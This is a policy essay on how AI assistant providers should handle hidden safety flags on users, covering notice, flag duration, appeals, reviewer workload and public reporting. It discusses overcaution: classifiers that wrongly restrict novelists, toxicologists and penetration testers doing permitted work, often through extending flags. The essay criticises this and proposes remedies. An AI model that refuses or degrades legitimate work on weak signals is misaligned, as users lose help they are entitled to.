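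Providers should still tell users about self-harm flags, but should word the notice differently. A person who has just come through a crisis may be upset to read that a company has labeled her a suicide risk. The provider could say that it is taking extra care because of what she wrote earlier, and let her ask for more detail.

A provider can tell a user about a restriction without lifting it. If a note describes a credible threat, the provider can keep the restriction in place while it considers the appeal.

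### Who checks the secret, and when it ends

Users can't challenge a flag they don't know about, so someone else has to do it for them. The team that wrote the flag is a poor choice, since it would be reviewing its own decision. It may also be overworked. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing chats it has to review.

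A senior employee outside that team could approve withholding notice for the first few days, when speed matters. After that, the decision should go to someone outside the company who can read the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, and can order disclosure. That person should also consider whether the flag is right, because the user can't appeal it yet.

The outside checker needs legal powers, because one who could only ask for records would be no use to a user whose restriction lasts for weeks. In February 2026, for example, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered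 OpenAI to produce the material in September, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order. OpenAI is entitled to seek that review, and the order may turn out to be too broad, but eight months after the first request, the commissioner still didn't have the documents.

American law on secret searches offers a model for delayed notice. A judge can let the police search a home and tell the occupant afterwards, normally within 30 days. The judge can extend the delay for good cause, usually by no more than 90 days at a time. Accepted reasons for delay include danger to someone's life, flight, destruction of evidence and intimidation of witnesses. An AI provider would give similar reasons, but the police have to persuade a judge and expect to tell the person eventually.

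A provider could follow the same pattern. On the day it decided to withhold notice, it would record the reason and a date when the delay ends unless the outside reviewer renews it. If the police ask for a delay, they should do so in writing and give an end date. Notice should come sooner if the reason no longer applies, for example because officers have made an arrest or closed the inquiry. If a former partner is still in danger, the reviewer can keep renewing the delay.

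The notice should cover the referral as well as the restriction. If officers investigate the novelist and decide she is harmless, she should learn that her provider reported her and which messages it gave them. She could then ask the police to correct their record.

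## How long should a flag last?

If the novelist never receives a notice, or appeals and loses, how much the flag harms her depends largely on how long it lasts.

### How errors accumulate

The number of people who carry a wrong flag at any moment is roughly the number of new errors per month times how many months each one lasts. If a provider makes 10,000 errors a month and lifts every flag after a month, about 10,000 people carry a wrong flag at any time. If each flag lasts seven years, the longest that Anthropic may keep its safety scores, the total climbs for seven years and levels off at 840,000.

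Duration can therefore matter more than accuracy. A detector that made only 1,000 errors a month but attached seven-year flags would leave 84,000 people wrongly flagged, over eight times as many as the worse detector would with one-month flags. Shortening a flag is also easier than building a detector with a tenth of the errors. However, a short flag expires as quickly for dangerous users as for harmless ones.

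### Fixed terms and extending terms

One way to keep dangerous users flagged is to restart the flag's term with each new trigger, much as OpenAI's account-level checks did in June. The alternative is a fixed term, with any triggers during that term ignored.

Suppose a penetration tester's legitimate work triggers a three-month flag at random, once every two months on average. The average number of triggers per month, λ, is then 0.5, and the length of the term in months, *T*, is 3.

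Under the fixed rule, her time alternates between flagged periods of length *T* and clear periods that last until the next trigger, which takes 1/λ months on average. The share of time she spends flagged is

*T* / (*T* + 1/λ) = λ*T* / (1 + λ*T*).

That is three months in every five, or 60%.

Under the extending rule, she is clear only if she has set off no trigger in the past *T* months. For events that occur at random, the chance of none in that time is e^(−λ*T*), so the share of time she spends flagged is

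1 − e^(−λ*T*).

With λ*T* = 1.5, this comes to 78%. Each unbroken flagged period now averages (e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ months, or about seven instead of three.

| Average frequency of triggers | Time flagged, fixed three-month term | Time flagged, extending three-month term | Average flagged period if extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once every two years | 11% | 12% | 3.2 months |
| Once every six months | 33% | 39% | 3.9 months |
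| Once every two months | 60% | 78% | 7 months |
| Once a month | 75% | 95% | 19 months |
| Twice a month | 86% | 99.8% | 17 years |

The choice of rule hardly affects someone who triggers the classifier once every two years. For someone who triggers it twice a month, the extending rule makes a flag with a nominal three-month term last 17 years on average. The users in the bottom rows are mostly people whose jobs make them look dangerous, along with people who are dangerous.

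These figures assume triggers arrive independently. A tester who does all her risky-looking work in one fortnight and then writes reports for two months would spend less time flagged than the table indicates. A flag can also make further triggers more likely, because stricter filters catch more. If the tester's trigger rate doubled to once a month while she was flagged, the extending rule would keep her flagged about 90% of the time.

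The fixed rule's obvious weakness is that it can release a user the day after a new alarming request. The provider could avoid this by extending a flag only when a person confirms that the new trigger was a real violation. The tester's ordinary work would then stop renewing her flag, while someone who kept asking for help with an attack would stay restricted. Shorter terms would also help her. With a seven-day term, like that of OpenAI's cybersecurity limit, she would spend 10% or 11% of her time restricted under either rule.

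A flag's duration also has to be counted from the date of the user's actions, not the date the software last updated its note about them. If a model condenses the novelist's note in June, the new summary still describes questions she asked in March. Dating it June would extend her flag without any new trigger.

### When the risk no longer justifies the flag

A simple expiry rule is to end a flag when the user's estimated risk falls below the level that would justify a new flag. Otherwise a provider would treat two people with the same current risk differently only because it flagged one of them long ago.

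Suppose the risk starts at *r* and drifts down toward the background risk *b* of an ordinary user, with the excess over the background halving every *h* months. The flag should then end after

*h* × log₂((*r* − *b*) / (*k* − *b*))

months, where *k* is the threshold for imposing a flag.

In the earlier example of a detector for rare dangers, about 8.3% of flagged users were dangerous, against 0.01% of all users. If the excess over that base rate halves every six months, a flagged user's risk is about 4.2% after six months, 2.1% after a year and just over 1% after 18 months. If a flag should expire when the risk falls to about 1%, this one should last about 18 months.

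The novelist was never dangerous, so her own risk stays the same over those 18 months. The 8.3% is an average for everyone with the same flag, and the estimate falls because going without another sign is evidence that a user is harmless. If half of the dangerous users would give another sign within six months and harmless users gave none, six quiet months would roughly halve the estimate for each user who had given no further sign.

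The term depends heavily on how fast the excess declines. If the excess halved every three months, the flag would last about nine months, and if it halved every year, about three years. Lowering the threshold matters less, since halving it adds only about one halving period. Flags upheld by human review would last longer. In the earlier example, about 45% of flags were correct after a good review, and a flag that starts at 45% would take 33 months to fall to 1%.

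The threshold depends on what the restriction does. A threshold of 1% makes sense if restricting a dangerous user prevents 99 times as much harm as restricting a harmless user causes. A ban harms a harmless user far more than extra screening does, so it needs a higher threshold unless it also prevents proportionately more harm. If the threshold for a ban were 5%, the ban in the main example would end after about four months, while extra screening could continue until month 18. One flag can thus justify restrictions that weaken over time instead of a single one that ends all at once.

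Nobody has measured the inputs for AI assistants. Providers haven't published the share of flagged users who are dangerous, the background rate, how fast the risk fades, how much harm each restriction prevents, or how much it burdens a harmless user. The 18-month term therefore only illustrates the rule and is not a recommendation. But a provider that sets any term is making assumptions about these numbers, and it could at least publish those assumptions.

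### How quickly does risk fade?

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades because employers want to know when an old arrest stops mattering. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) used the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York in 1980. For selected ages and crimes, they calculated the chance of a new arrest in each later year among people who had not been rearrested before then.

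The chance of a new arrest fell steeply at first and then leveled off. For people first arrested at 18, it dropped to the arrest rate of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years if that first arrest was for robbery, 4.3 for aggravated assault and 3.8 for burglary. The times were longer for those first arrested at 16 and shorter for those first arrested at 20. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the data didn't include arrests in other states.

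The result depends heavily on the comparison group. The general population includes people with recent arrests, and the annual chance of arrest at the crossing point was still close to 10%. People with an old arrest remained slightly riskier than people who had never been arrested, even after 20 years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore based the wait on how much extra risk an employer would accept. For someone arrested at 18, an employer who accepted five percentage points would wait 4.8 years after a property crime and 8 years after a violent one, and an employer who accepted less would wait longer.

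*Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (2017) objects to relying almost entirely on the time since the last offense. It argues that such standards can be so strict that many employees without a record would fail them, so employers should compare an applicant's risk with the risk they already accept in their workforce. The provider of an assistant would likewise compare a flagged toxicologist with the unflagged toxicologists it already serves, not with the average user.

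More recent work supports updating the estimate over time. In *Providing Another Chance* (2022), Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues propose a "reset principle", under which a background check estimates a person's risk on the day of the check rather than the day of the conviction. They built a model on North Carolina convictions. Their summary, *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), reports that the data covered more than a million people and that, after enough time without a new conviction, people who started in the highest-risk group looked similar to those who started in the lowest.

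Bushway and colleagues recommend that such models use convictions rather than arrests. This advice matters even more for flags. If a provider counted each new classifier label as a relapse, the novelist would seem to relapse whenever she started a chapter, and people like her would appear to stay dangerous for years. The provider should count only violations that a person has confirmed.

Some risks fade slowly even though few people reoffend. *The long term recidivism risk of young sexual offenders*, a study of England and Wales, found that 7% of juvenile sexual offenders had a new conviction for a sexual offense within five years and 13% within 35 years. Their risk took 17 years to become statistically indistinguishable from that of people without a conviction. Waiting for the two groups to match would place a 17-year burden on the large majority who never reoffended. A rule based on a fixed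 level of risk could release many of them sooner.

None of these periods can be applied directly to flags, because a criminal record concerns an event that police or a court examined, while many flags rest on a model's guess about what someone meant. Online sanctions are a closer match, and the risk of a repeat sanction is concentrated in a much shorter time. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block for offenses such as personal attacks or edit warring. Moderators blocked 15.4% of them again within a week and 38.5% within six months, which implies that the risk in the first week was more than 10 times the weekly average for the rest of the six months. Among editors who were blocked a second time at any point, the median gap was 32 days.

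The rate declines partly because the most quarrelsome editors get their second block early, leaving a calmer group behind. This doesn't matter for setting an expiry date, because a provider only needs to know how risky the remaining people are. A bigger problem is that 30% of the editors stopped commenting within six months, and someone who has left can't get a second block.

Editors blocked for more than a day were about as likely to reoffend as those with shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30%, compared with 24%). Editors whose blocks a moderator shortened on appeal reoffended less, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Moderators tend to shorten blocks for people who apologize, so the shorter block may not be why these editors reoffended less.

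Meta reached a similar conclusion about Facebook. Bickert (2023), then the company's vice president of content policy, writes in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that nearly 80% of users with few strikes didn't violate its rules again in the next 60 days. She adds that Facebook's old 30-day blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. While users can't post, the company can't see whether they would break the rules again. Heavily restricting an assistant account has the same drawback, since the provider learns little about whether the risk has faded.

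All this evidence concerns frequent, visible misconduct. Someone planning a single attack may be quiet for months, so the Wikipedia figures can't show that a flag for violence should lapse after a few weeks. They better support short-lived flags for ordinary rule-breaking.

### Who gains and who pays when a record disappears?

Credit markets provide evidence on what happens when lenders lose access to an accurate negative record. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), Musto followed Americans before and after their bankruptcies dropped off their credit reports at the ten-year limit. Those who had scored in the 40th to 50th percentile moved past 19% of the population on average, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800.

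The gain in scores disappeared within a year, and by 18 months the scores were lower than the old ones would have predicted. In a larger dataset, former bankrupts whose records had been removed also borrowed more and were more likely to fall behind on payments. The estimate of the timing is based on only 96 people, but the overall finding suggests that a ten-year-old record is still useful to lenders.

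Musto argues that removing the bankruptcy record itself led to excessive credit and so to more missed payments. Similarly, lifting a flag could lead an assistant to give a user help that the provider would have refused with the flag in place. But a bankruptcy is a documented fact, while most of the flags in the example were wrong, so the provider loses much less information when one lapses.

Deleting a record can also harm other people. In 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting certain defaults, which cleared the records of about 2.8 million people. Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman studied the effects in a 2018 working paper, *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*. Lenders could no longer tell these people from similar borrowers who had always paid, so people with cleared records looked safer and those who had always paid looked riskier. Borrowing rose by 11.8%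 among people whose predicted risk fell and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted risk rose. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The people who lost most included poorer borrowers with short credit histories and no defaults. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman concludes that often "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help."

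American studies found less harm. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that when the credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies in 2017, people whose records were removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from groups in which the records were common to groups in which they were rare. Total credit didn't change significantly, and people with low scores gained overall.

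The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* summarizes research that used car loan data to estimate the cost of removing bankruptcy records. The removals transferred about $19 million a year to former bankrupts and cost society about $598,000, or three cents per dollar transferred. Whether deletion is worthwhile thus seems to depend on how many records are removed at once, how much they predict and what else lenders know.

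With AI assistants, unflagged users who ask questions similar to those of flagged users would be in the position of Chile's reliable borrowers. If a law made a provider delete every flag after a month, the provider might give stricter answers about poisons to everyone, including toxicologists who had never been flagged. A provider that could keep well-supported flags for longer would have less reason to do that. This suggests that flags should last longer when the evidence is stronger, since dropping a weak flag early does other users little harm.

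The credit studies can't settle how to treat dangers to life. A lender that misjudges a borrower loses money and can spread the loss across its customers, but the harm from lifting a flag on a violent person falls on the victim.

### Permanent bans and periodic review

For some conduct, any fixed end date for a flag seems too soon. According to Tech Brew (2026), Meta permanently disabled a prominent Instagram account in 2025 for repeated severe violations, including threats against a female journalist, even though the account had too few strikes for an automatic ban. If the ban had expired after a year, the owner could have returned to the service where the journalist had received the threats. Meta can also disable accounts outright over terrorism, organized hate or child exploitation.

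Meta's Oversight Board upheld the ban in June 2026, but its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) also raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts. According to Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans*, the Board thinks a permanent ban can cut people off from vital contacts and harm their mental health and finances. The Board asked for consistent rules, clear information and ways to appeal.

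The risk-based rule can make a ban permanent in practice. Suppose human reviewers are 90% sure that a user was planning to kill someone, and that the excess risk halves every five years. The excess risk would then take more than 32 years to fall to 1%. But a provider that bans someone forever is predicting their behavior decades ahead from evidence it may delete within a few years.

Periodic review can keep such a ban in place without relying on that prediction. A flag with automatic expiry ends on its date unless someone renews it. Under periodic review, the flag stays in force, but a person has to decide on set dates whether it is still justified. This prevents a dangerous user from waiting for the flag to lapse, while giving a harmless user more than one chance to have it lifted.

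If staff fall behind and miss a flag's date, automatic expiry lifts the restrictions on a dangerous user, while periodic review leaves a harmless user restricted. The better default therefore depends on the evidence for the flag. A ban for a confirmed threat against a named person should continue until a reviewer lifts it, but a note that no person has checked, like the novelist's, should expire automatically.

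Similar arrangements exist or have been proposed elsewhere. Research published by the UK government describes guidance that lowers a sexual offender's risk category by one step for every five years without an offense, and found some support for it in a small sample. The study of juvenile sexual offenders recommends reviewing their registration after a period without convictions. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger wants the site's indefinite blocks to be extremely rare, to require the agreement of at least three administrators, and to have guaranteed periodic review.

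A user's ban from an AI assistant is harder to review than a criminal record because a banned user has no chance to behave well on the service. Blumstein and Nakamura point out that people in prison aren't at risk of a new arrest until their release, so years in custody don't count as years without crime. Likewise, two years without a violation are little evidence of better behavior if the user couldn't log in.

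A reviewer would have to look for other evidence, such as whether the police have closed their inquiry, whether a court has acquitted the user, and whether the threatened person is still in danger. The user may have opened other accounts to get around the ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The provider may also have found that the classifier behind the original flag was unreliable. If the evidence remains unclear, the reviewer could restore limited access with stricter filters, which would give the next reviewer a record of the user's behavior to assess.

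The review workload grows with the number of bans in force. A provider that permanently banned 10,000 people a year for severe conduct would have 100,000 bans after a decade. Reviewing each one every two years would mean 50,000 reviews a year. At 20 minutes each, these would occupy about nine full-time staff. The number of reviews would keep rising unless reviewers lifted some bans or the provider reviewed later cases only on request. A user who asked would then need to know when the next review was due, which is hard to arrange if the provider has deleted every means of contacting them.

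## What procedure should users have?

Legal scholars began to work out how people could contest a computer's judgment long before AI assistants had memory. Their work covers most parts of a procedure for flags, but it doesn't settle how much procedure each kind of flag should require.

### From welfare software to a right to contest AI

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examined software that American agencies used to end welfare benefits, keep people off flights and remove voters from the rolls. Programmers sometimes changed policies when they turned them into code. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, which Citron thought was arguably a new rule adopted without a chance for public comment. Officials who heard appeals tended to presume the computer was right, and some systems kept no record of how they reached a decision.

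Citron wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision. She proposed that agencies teach hearing officers about people's tendency to trust machines and require them to explain in detail any reliance on the computer's findings. Independent experts would write test cases, which the agency would run before launch and after every policy change.

Citron also found that the *Mathews* test handles fixed costs badly. Suppose engineers need 500 hours to find out why a classifier flags toxicologists as poisoners. No court would order that work for one toxicologist, but if the repair clears 5,000 of them, the work comes to six minutes per person.

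Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, extended the idea to private companies that make predictions about people, such as the retailer Target, which guessed from purchases that customers were pregnant. They proposed notice, a hearing and an impartial adjudicator, with more process for more serious decisions. If a company had security or trade secrets to protect, a "neutral data arbiter" such as the Federal Trade Commission could examine the evidence instead. They preferred audits by public agencies for harms that people never notice. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, also wanted regulators to test scoring systems and individuals to be able to challenge their scores.

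American proposals for regulating AI have since concentrated on audits and risk assessments. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest as well. They sort such rights along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains. On the first axis, a *rule* sets details such as notice and deadlines in advance, while a *standard* only declares that people may contest and leaves the details for later. The second axis separates purely procedural rights from those that also include grounds on which the person should win. Flags need rules, because under a standard the provider would probably fill in the details itself. They also need grounds, because without them a reviewer could hear the crime novelist's objection and still leave the flag in place.

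Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a decision can follow correctly from the available data and still be wrong about the person. The novelist's note may be like that, since people who ask about undetectable poisons probably are more dangerous than average. Explaining the classifier to her wouldn't help. But the researchers argue that the provider should, by its own standards, reverse a decision if the data were wrong, if equally good models disagree about the person, or if the decision neglected evidence that outweighs the rest, such as her publishing contract.

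*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, no evidence, no forum, no standard for winning, or no remedy after winning. The doctoral student whose account reportedly stayed locked after OpenAI withdrew the warning had no remedy. Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among those with an outcome, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. This gap doesn't show that access to evidence causes success, because evidence may simply come out more often in strong cases, and one researcher coded all the cases.

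Stewart's remedy is to let people change the inputs and see whether the decision changes, but a poisoner could use that to find wording that avoids a flag. A reviewer could safely run a narrower test by sending the assistant the novelist's question about heart tablets several times with the note and several times without it. Comparing the answers would show whether the note affects them.

### The case for less procedure

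American courts let online services drop users largely as they like. *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) reviewed 62 cases about closed accounts and removed content and found that the services had won essentially all of them. Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits, also blocked all six platform cases in Stewart's collection, even after full scrutiny of the algorithm. Goldman and Miers defend this freedom, arguing that services compete partly through their house rules and that a law requiring them to carry everything legal would force many to stop hosting users' content.

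That is a good argument against telling a provider whom to serve, but a duty to give reasons and hear an appeal would not change the provider's rules. A provider could still refuse to discuss poisons with anyone. Competition over rules also depends on customers seeing them, and nobody can see a hidden note. In *Deplatforming*, Sitaraman (2023) goes further and lists the need for public governance among the lessons for designing reasonable exclusions.

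Users can switch to another assistant, often for free. That is enough for someone who asks for a recipe twice a month, but it works less well for a novelist whose assistant has three years of notes on her characters, her editor's preferences and her father's medicines. She may be able to export her chats, but another company's assistant may not use them in the same way. The GDPR's right to move data between companies covers data that a person provided, so it may not cover a memory summary that a model inferred. She also has no reason to leave over a note she doesn't know about. The chemistry student can't switch unless the study app changes its supplier.

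Users already report this loss. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) sorted 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI and found complaints about wrongful bans that cost people their conversation histories and left them without human recourse. The posts can't show how common this is, because Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public. The study may also have missed many bans, since its filter was meant to drop posts with only generic complaints about account access.

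Procedure costs money, and human review may not even improve decisions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, criticizes the impulse to require a human in the loop when automation performs well in many high-stakes fields. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Both are reasons not to have staff review a classifier's decision using only the same text. These reasons are weaker when the user provides information the classifier didn't have, such as the novelist's contract.

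Dangerous users will appeal too, and a chatbot can write them a plausible story in seconds. The provider can limit the harm by keeping serious restrictions in force during the appeal and by keeping its thresholds secret. Some appeals based on forged documents, such as contracts, will still succeed. This does little harm if the restriction only made the assistant's answers about plants more guarded, but someone could die if it was a ban for threats. Reviewers should therefore ask for stronger proof when lifting the restriction would be more dangerous.

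The objection about systematic error is the hardest to answer. If a faulty classifier banned 10,000 toxicologists and they appealed at Anthropic's latest rate of 3.5 per 100 bans, reviewers would see 350 appeals, scattered over months. Even if every appeal succeeded, 9,650 toxicologists would stay banned. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) reply that individual challenges can expose systemic errors, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that this can save money in the long run. But appeals expose a systemic error only if someone looks for the pattern. A provider should therefore record the cause of every reversal and, when one trigger produces a cluster of reversals, recheck every flag from that trigger, whether or not the user appealed.

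### A procedure scaled to consequence

Powell treated due process as flexible, with protections that depend on the situation. Goldman observes in *Content Moderation Remedies* that internet services respond in varied ways. AI providers do too, so one appeal form can't suit every response. The table proposes a procedure for each level. A provider could delay notice at any level, but only for a specific reason that an outside reviewer checks.

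| Consequence | Notice and reasons | Reviewer | Deadline | Correction | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded answers | When the provider writes the note: its category and a summary of the grounds | Software may lift the restriction; only a person may refuse | Explanation reaches the model at once; decision in 14 days | Delete the note and its copies, or attach the explanation | 90 days after the conversation |
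| Slower or weaker service | At the first affected request, naming the account's history as the cause | A person who knows the field | 3 working days | Lift the check and record the user's verified work | 7 days, unless a person confirms a new violation |
| Teen mode | Email and prompt on the day of the change | Automated age check, or a person for those who can't use it | Minutes for the check; 7 days for a person | The settled age replaces the prediction | When a check or new estimate shows an adult; new estimate every 6 months |
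| Ban | Rule, messages and dates, in advance unless delay is dangerous | A person before the ban, a separate team on appeal, then an outside body | 14 days for the team; 60 for the outside body | Restore the account, memory and paid time, and lift linked flags | One year for ordinary violations; review every two years for confirmed threats |
| Report to police or another company | When the danger has passed, with a copy of what the provider sent | Two trained people before; an outside reviewer after | Outside review within 72 hours | Send a correction to every recipient | When an inquiry clears the user; otherwise review every two years |

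For guarded answers, the private interest is small in each reply but grows over months, and the risk of error is high when the danger is rare. An automatic notice costs almost nothing, while having a person check every note would be expensive. Everyone should therefore get the notice, with human review for those who ask. The Reddit research links explanations to a greater sense of fairness, but nobody appears to have tested notices about safety notes. The 90-day term is a judgment, borrowed from YouTube's strikes. So is the decision to leave out an outside appeal, because the ruling would probably come too late to matter.

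Slower or weaker service matters little to most people but a lot to a penetration tester whose work repeatedly triggers it. Reviewers who know security could clear her quickly, and one good decision prevents many later checks. The case for a fixed term is based on a calculation about repeated triggers, and OpenAI's seven-day cybersecurity limit, with human review before it restricts an individual, is evidence that such a term is workable. The three-day deadline is a judgment, but the deadline has to be short because a decision on day eight would be useless. If the provider misses the deadline, the check should end, because the provider controls the queue.

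Teen mode affects many adults, and an age check can settle most of their cases easily, with little need for human judgment. OpenAI already runs most of this procedure. The version proposed here adds a way for everyone to contest teen mode, including people whose accounts aren't currently eligible for verification. This addition rests on the judgment that a provider shouldn't impose a restriction without offering a way out.

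A ban can take away paid work tools and years of records, and Anthropic's reversals show that some bans are mistaken. Under the system the Supreme Court upheld in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Eldridge could reply before his disability payments stopped and have a full hearing afterwards. The same order suits bans on real people. Software can still close bulk spam accounts automatically, as long as any real person who turns out to own one can appeal.

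*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes an internal appeal unit that is structurally separate from the original decision-makers, with an ombud, tribunal or regulator above it. Reviewers would be guaranteed access to the record, and the provider couldn't choose which cases they heard. The outside ruling should also bind the provider, though the evidence for this is one laboratory game in which binding outside review made first decisions more accurate. At this level the provider should carry the burden of proof, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* recommends for automated decisions generally. When a flag leads to guarded answers, it seems reasonable to ask the user for an explanation first, because she may be the only one who has it.

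Police reports carry the greatest risk of harm both to an innocent person, if the report is wrong, and to a victim, if it is delayed. There is no time for the user to respond first, so the people who approve the report and the outside reviewer who examines it within days have to provide the safeguards. The provider should send the assistant's replies along with the user's messages. There are no published figures on how often such reports are wrong, so this row rests almost entirely on judgment.

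### What an appeal costs the user

An adult in teen mode may have to show his face or passport to prove his age, even though he never hid it. Persona deletes the images within seven days, which reduces the risk but doesn't help someone who won't upload them. A bank or phone company could instead confirm only that he is over 18, without sharing his name. Reviewers rarely need an ID for work-related flags. If a security tester is flagged, for example, the reviewer needs to know whether she has permission to attack the system, and a letter from her client is better evidence of that than a passport.

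When a user appeals a flag, a stranger reads their conversations. A novelist's chats, for example, may contain both her plot and her father's medical history, but the reviewer will judge her case more accurately after reading more of them. She should choose what to share beyond the flagged messages. The provider should use that material only for the appeal, then delete it and keep a short record of the decision. A user who refuses to share more can still appeal, though with weaker evidence.

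Waiting for an appeal can also harm users. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes a Twitter account that was locked in October 2021. Twitter told the user that they could still browse and send direct messages, but they could do neither while an appeal was pending. A banned assistant user should be able to download their chats and memories from the first day of the ban, except for material that is itself dangerous or illegal. Anthropic already offers this to all banned users, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

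An appeal can also carry a risk of punishment. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process, such as manifestly unfounded notices, may lead to action. Some deterrent is necessary, but a user who can't see the evidence can't tell whether her complaint is unfounded. A provider should penalize only appeals that contain deliberate lies or that challenge a reasoned decision again without adding anything new. Users who can't manage an appeal need someone to act for them. *Contestable AI by Design* proposes letting third parties contest decisions on behalf of individuals, so the makers of the study app could appeal for the chemistry student.

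### How many reviewers?

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. The minutes per appeal in the table are assumptions, as is the figure of 900 working hours per full-time reviewer in six months.

| Minutes per appeal | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,000 | 37 |
| 20 | 133,000 | 147 |
| 60 | 398,000 | 442 |

If each review takes 20 minutes and each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the reviews would cost about $15 million a year. Reviewers would spend roughly three hours for each of the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed. That is a modest amount of time to restore an account that someone depends on, but a lot for one opened last week.

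Sorting the appeals would reduce the number of reviewers needed. If 80% take three minutes because they involve obvious spammers or obvious mistakes, and the rest take 45 minutes, 84 reviewers are enough. Better notice would increase the number needed. If users who don't currently know about their flags started to appeal and total appeals rose fivefold, the provider would need about 420 reviewers with sorting, or 740 at a flat 20 minutes per appeal.

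*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests that a conversational system could take in appeals and summarize them for human reviewers. This might improve the hearing as well as cut its cost. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court worried that many welfare recipients couldn't write effectively or adapt a letter to the official's concerns. Unlike a form, a chatbot can follow up on a user's answers. But its summary could repeat the classifier's mistake, so the reviewer should also read the user's own words.

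### The novelist's appeal, step by step

The novelist asks her last question about poison on 8 March, and the provider writes its note the same day. Nothing in her chats identifies a victim, so the provider has no reason to delay notice. On 9 March she gets a message saying that some answers will be more cautious because she asked about poisons that make a death look natural. It gives the category as "possible harm to others" and the end date as 6 June.

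In her appeal, she writes that she is working on a crime novel. The intake system prompts her to explain what the answers were for and provide any evidence a reviewer could check. She uploads the first page of her contract, with the fee blacked out, and the chapter in which a doctor mistakes the poisoning for heart failure. Her explanation immediately goes into the assistant's context beside the note, but it might not change the assistant's answers yet because the provider hasn't verified any of it.

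A reviewer who had no part in setting the flag opens the case on 17 March. To avoid being swayed by the label, the reviewer reads the conversation and her explanation first. The publisher exists and lists her earlier books, and the chapter uses the details she asked about. The reviewer can't know what she was thinking but doesn't need to, because the contract and the chapter account for her questions and nothing else in the record suggests a threat.

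On 19 March the provider deletes the note and everything derived from it, and stores a marker that stops the software from drawing the same conclusion from the same messages. The provider sends her the result and a list of what remains in backups. The reviewer records the cause of the error as missing context about fiction. If enough other writers win their appeals for that reason, the provider has to recheck the flags of writers who didn't appeal.

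At the end of March, her father takes his dose of heart tablets twice. She asks whether this is dangerous, and the assistant explains the warning signs and tells her to ring poison control right away.

If she had missed the message, the note would still have ended on 6 June. If she had been writing her first book and had no contract to show, the reviewer could have accepted the draft, or answered "can't tell" and let the note expire without renewal. If she later asked how to get a particular neighbor to drink the poison, the marker wouldn't protect her, because that request would be new evidence.

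### What providers should publish

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population may differ from what one person needs to understand and use a decision about them. The novelist's notice can't tell a regulator whether the system works, and an error rate can't tell her what to put in her appeal. Providers owe both. Every six months they should publish, for each type of flag:

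- how many flags they placed, how many are active, and how long the typical one lasts;
- how many users they notified, how many notices they delayed and for how long;
- appeals, reversals and the main causes of reversal, with accounts created by software counted separately;
- the median time to a decision and the time within which they decided 90% of appeals;
- the share of flags that a random audit found wrong, with its margin of error and the share that reviewers couldn't judge;
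- how often a deleted flag came back;
- how many reports they made to the police, and how many led to charges, ended without action or proved mistaken, as far as they can find out.

The audit takes much less work than the appeals. Checking 1,000 flags of each of the five kinds in the procedure, at 20 minutes a flag, takes about 1,700 hours, or slightly less than a year's work for one person. Comparing groups takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% for speakers of one dialect and 10% for speakers of another, auditors need about 700 flagged accounts from each group. Providers should also publish the results of Citron's test cases after each major change to a classifier, so that outsiders can quickly see whether the update has started to flag novelists.
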